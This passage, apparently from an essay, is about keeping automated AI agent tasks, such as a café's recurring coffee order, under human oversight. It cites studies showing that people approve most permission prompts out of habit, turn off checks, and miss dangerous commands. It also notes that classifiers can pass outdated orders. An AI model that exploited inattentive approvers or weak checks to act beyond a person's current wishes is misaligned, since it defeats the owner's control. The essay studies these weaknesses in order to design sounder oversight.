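Reporting only departures from the instruction would keep the messages rare enough to read. But she wouldn't hear about an ordinary order she no longer wanted, so the periodic renewal would still be necessary.

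### Do people read what they approve?

All of this takes someone's attention, and recent measurements suggest that people are less attentive when software prompts them often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

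Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

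Anthropic was arguing for its own new default, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't harm their own projects. People guarding their own money may do better. But the test environment alone doesn't explain why testers did so much worse after many prompts.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar change over several months in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of the reviewers' records, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenths. Approvals of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit best explains this pattern, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the AI agents had improved, reviewers would have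 been right to approve more of their work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code users, gives a more favourable picture. It reports that new users let the software run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who have had 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the software stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action.

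That argument is good when a programmer is watching the screen, but nobody is watching when a recurring task runs at nine on Monday. A user who stops approving each order can step in only if the design provides a chance to, such as the supplier's wait until noon.

These findings support a serious objection to frequent renewals. If the owner has to confirm her coffee order every week, she will soon do it without reading. She may then be worse off than if the software had never asked, because the law judges her assent by what she expresses, and she still expresses assent when she clicks out of habit.

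People may also avoid the requests altogether. Bucci and colleagues warn that users who face the same check for every action may grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that 62 per cent of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands.

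The best reply is to ask less often and about more important things, with how often depending on the stakes. Anthropic's figures give some support for this, since users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the same people who click through prompts are evidently willing to say no when asked about the direction of the work. For the café, that favours asking "Do you still want 40 kg a week through the summer?" over "Allow this order?"

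An automated classifier can handle some routine checks, but it can't answer that question. Anthropic designed its classifier to block dangerous actions and to check that the rest fit the user's intent. When an order is stale, the classifier's main evidence of that intent may be the January prompt, which the order matches.

### How often should the owner review the order?

A simple model shows how the stakes could set the interval. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

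Suppose the owner reviews the task every T weeks, and each review takes c in time and attention. Changes that make the task stale occur at random, on average λ times per week. A stale task loses L per week until the next review, when she notices the change and fixes the task.

Reviews cost c/T per week. A change arrives, on average, halfway between two reviews, so it costs LT/2 before she catches it. With λ changes per week, the total weekly cost is

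c/T + λLT/2

A longer interval saves on reviews but lets stale orders run for longer. The total is lowest where the two costs are equal, at

T = √(2c/λL)

For the café, suppose a review costs $20 and each stale week loses the full $800. With one change a year, λ is 1/52, so the best review interval is about 1.6 weeks and the total cost is about $25 a week. For a news digest that costs $5 to review and wastes $5 a week when stale, the best interval is about 10 weeks.

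The owner doesn't need to find the exact best interval. Reviewing every second Monday costs about 60 cents a week more than the best interval, and doubling the best interval raises the total cost by 25%. Reviewing every three months would cost about $102 a week, almost all of it in unwanted coffee. An agreement that automated orders lapse after three months without reconfirmation would therefore be a useful backstop for the café but a poor main safeguard.

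Other measures can lengthen the interval. Suppose the automatic checks before each order catch three changes in four, and the owner can use or resell most of the surplus coffee, so that a week of outdated orders costs her only $200. The best interval rises to about six and a half weeks. With better checks, she would get fewer requests for her attention and be more likely to read them.

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any time. If the owner knows in advance when her building work will start, she should review the task just before then, whatever the formula gives. The formula also leaves out signs that might alert her between reviews, such as bags piling up in the store room, and it works less well if several changes often fall within one interval.

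Its most doubtful assumption is that every review catches the change. If each review has only a 50% chance of catching it, a stale task runs for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half of one, and the best interval falls to about 0.9 weeks. But if she misses changes because reviews are frequent, reviewing more often could make matters worse. Making each review harder to skim might work better, for example by requiring her to type in how many kilos she wants.

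The model fails for a single irreversible act. Suppose the supplier's website offers a discount for a two-year contract, and the run commits the café to 104 weekly orders worth $83,200. The loss occurs all at once, so reviewing the task more often wouldn't reduce it. The owner needs a rule that blocks any commitment beyond the next delivery unless she approves it.

Such requests should be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions it sampled appeared irreversible, although nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easier to undo than a signed contract. The owner is also more likely to read a single request about $83,200 than a weekly request about $800.
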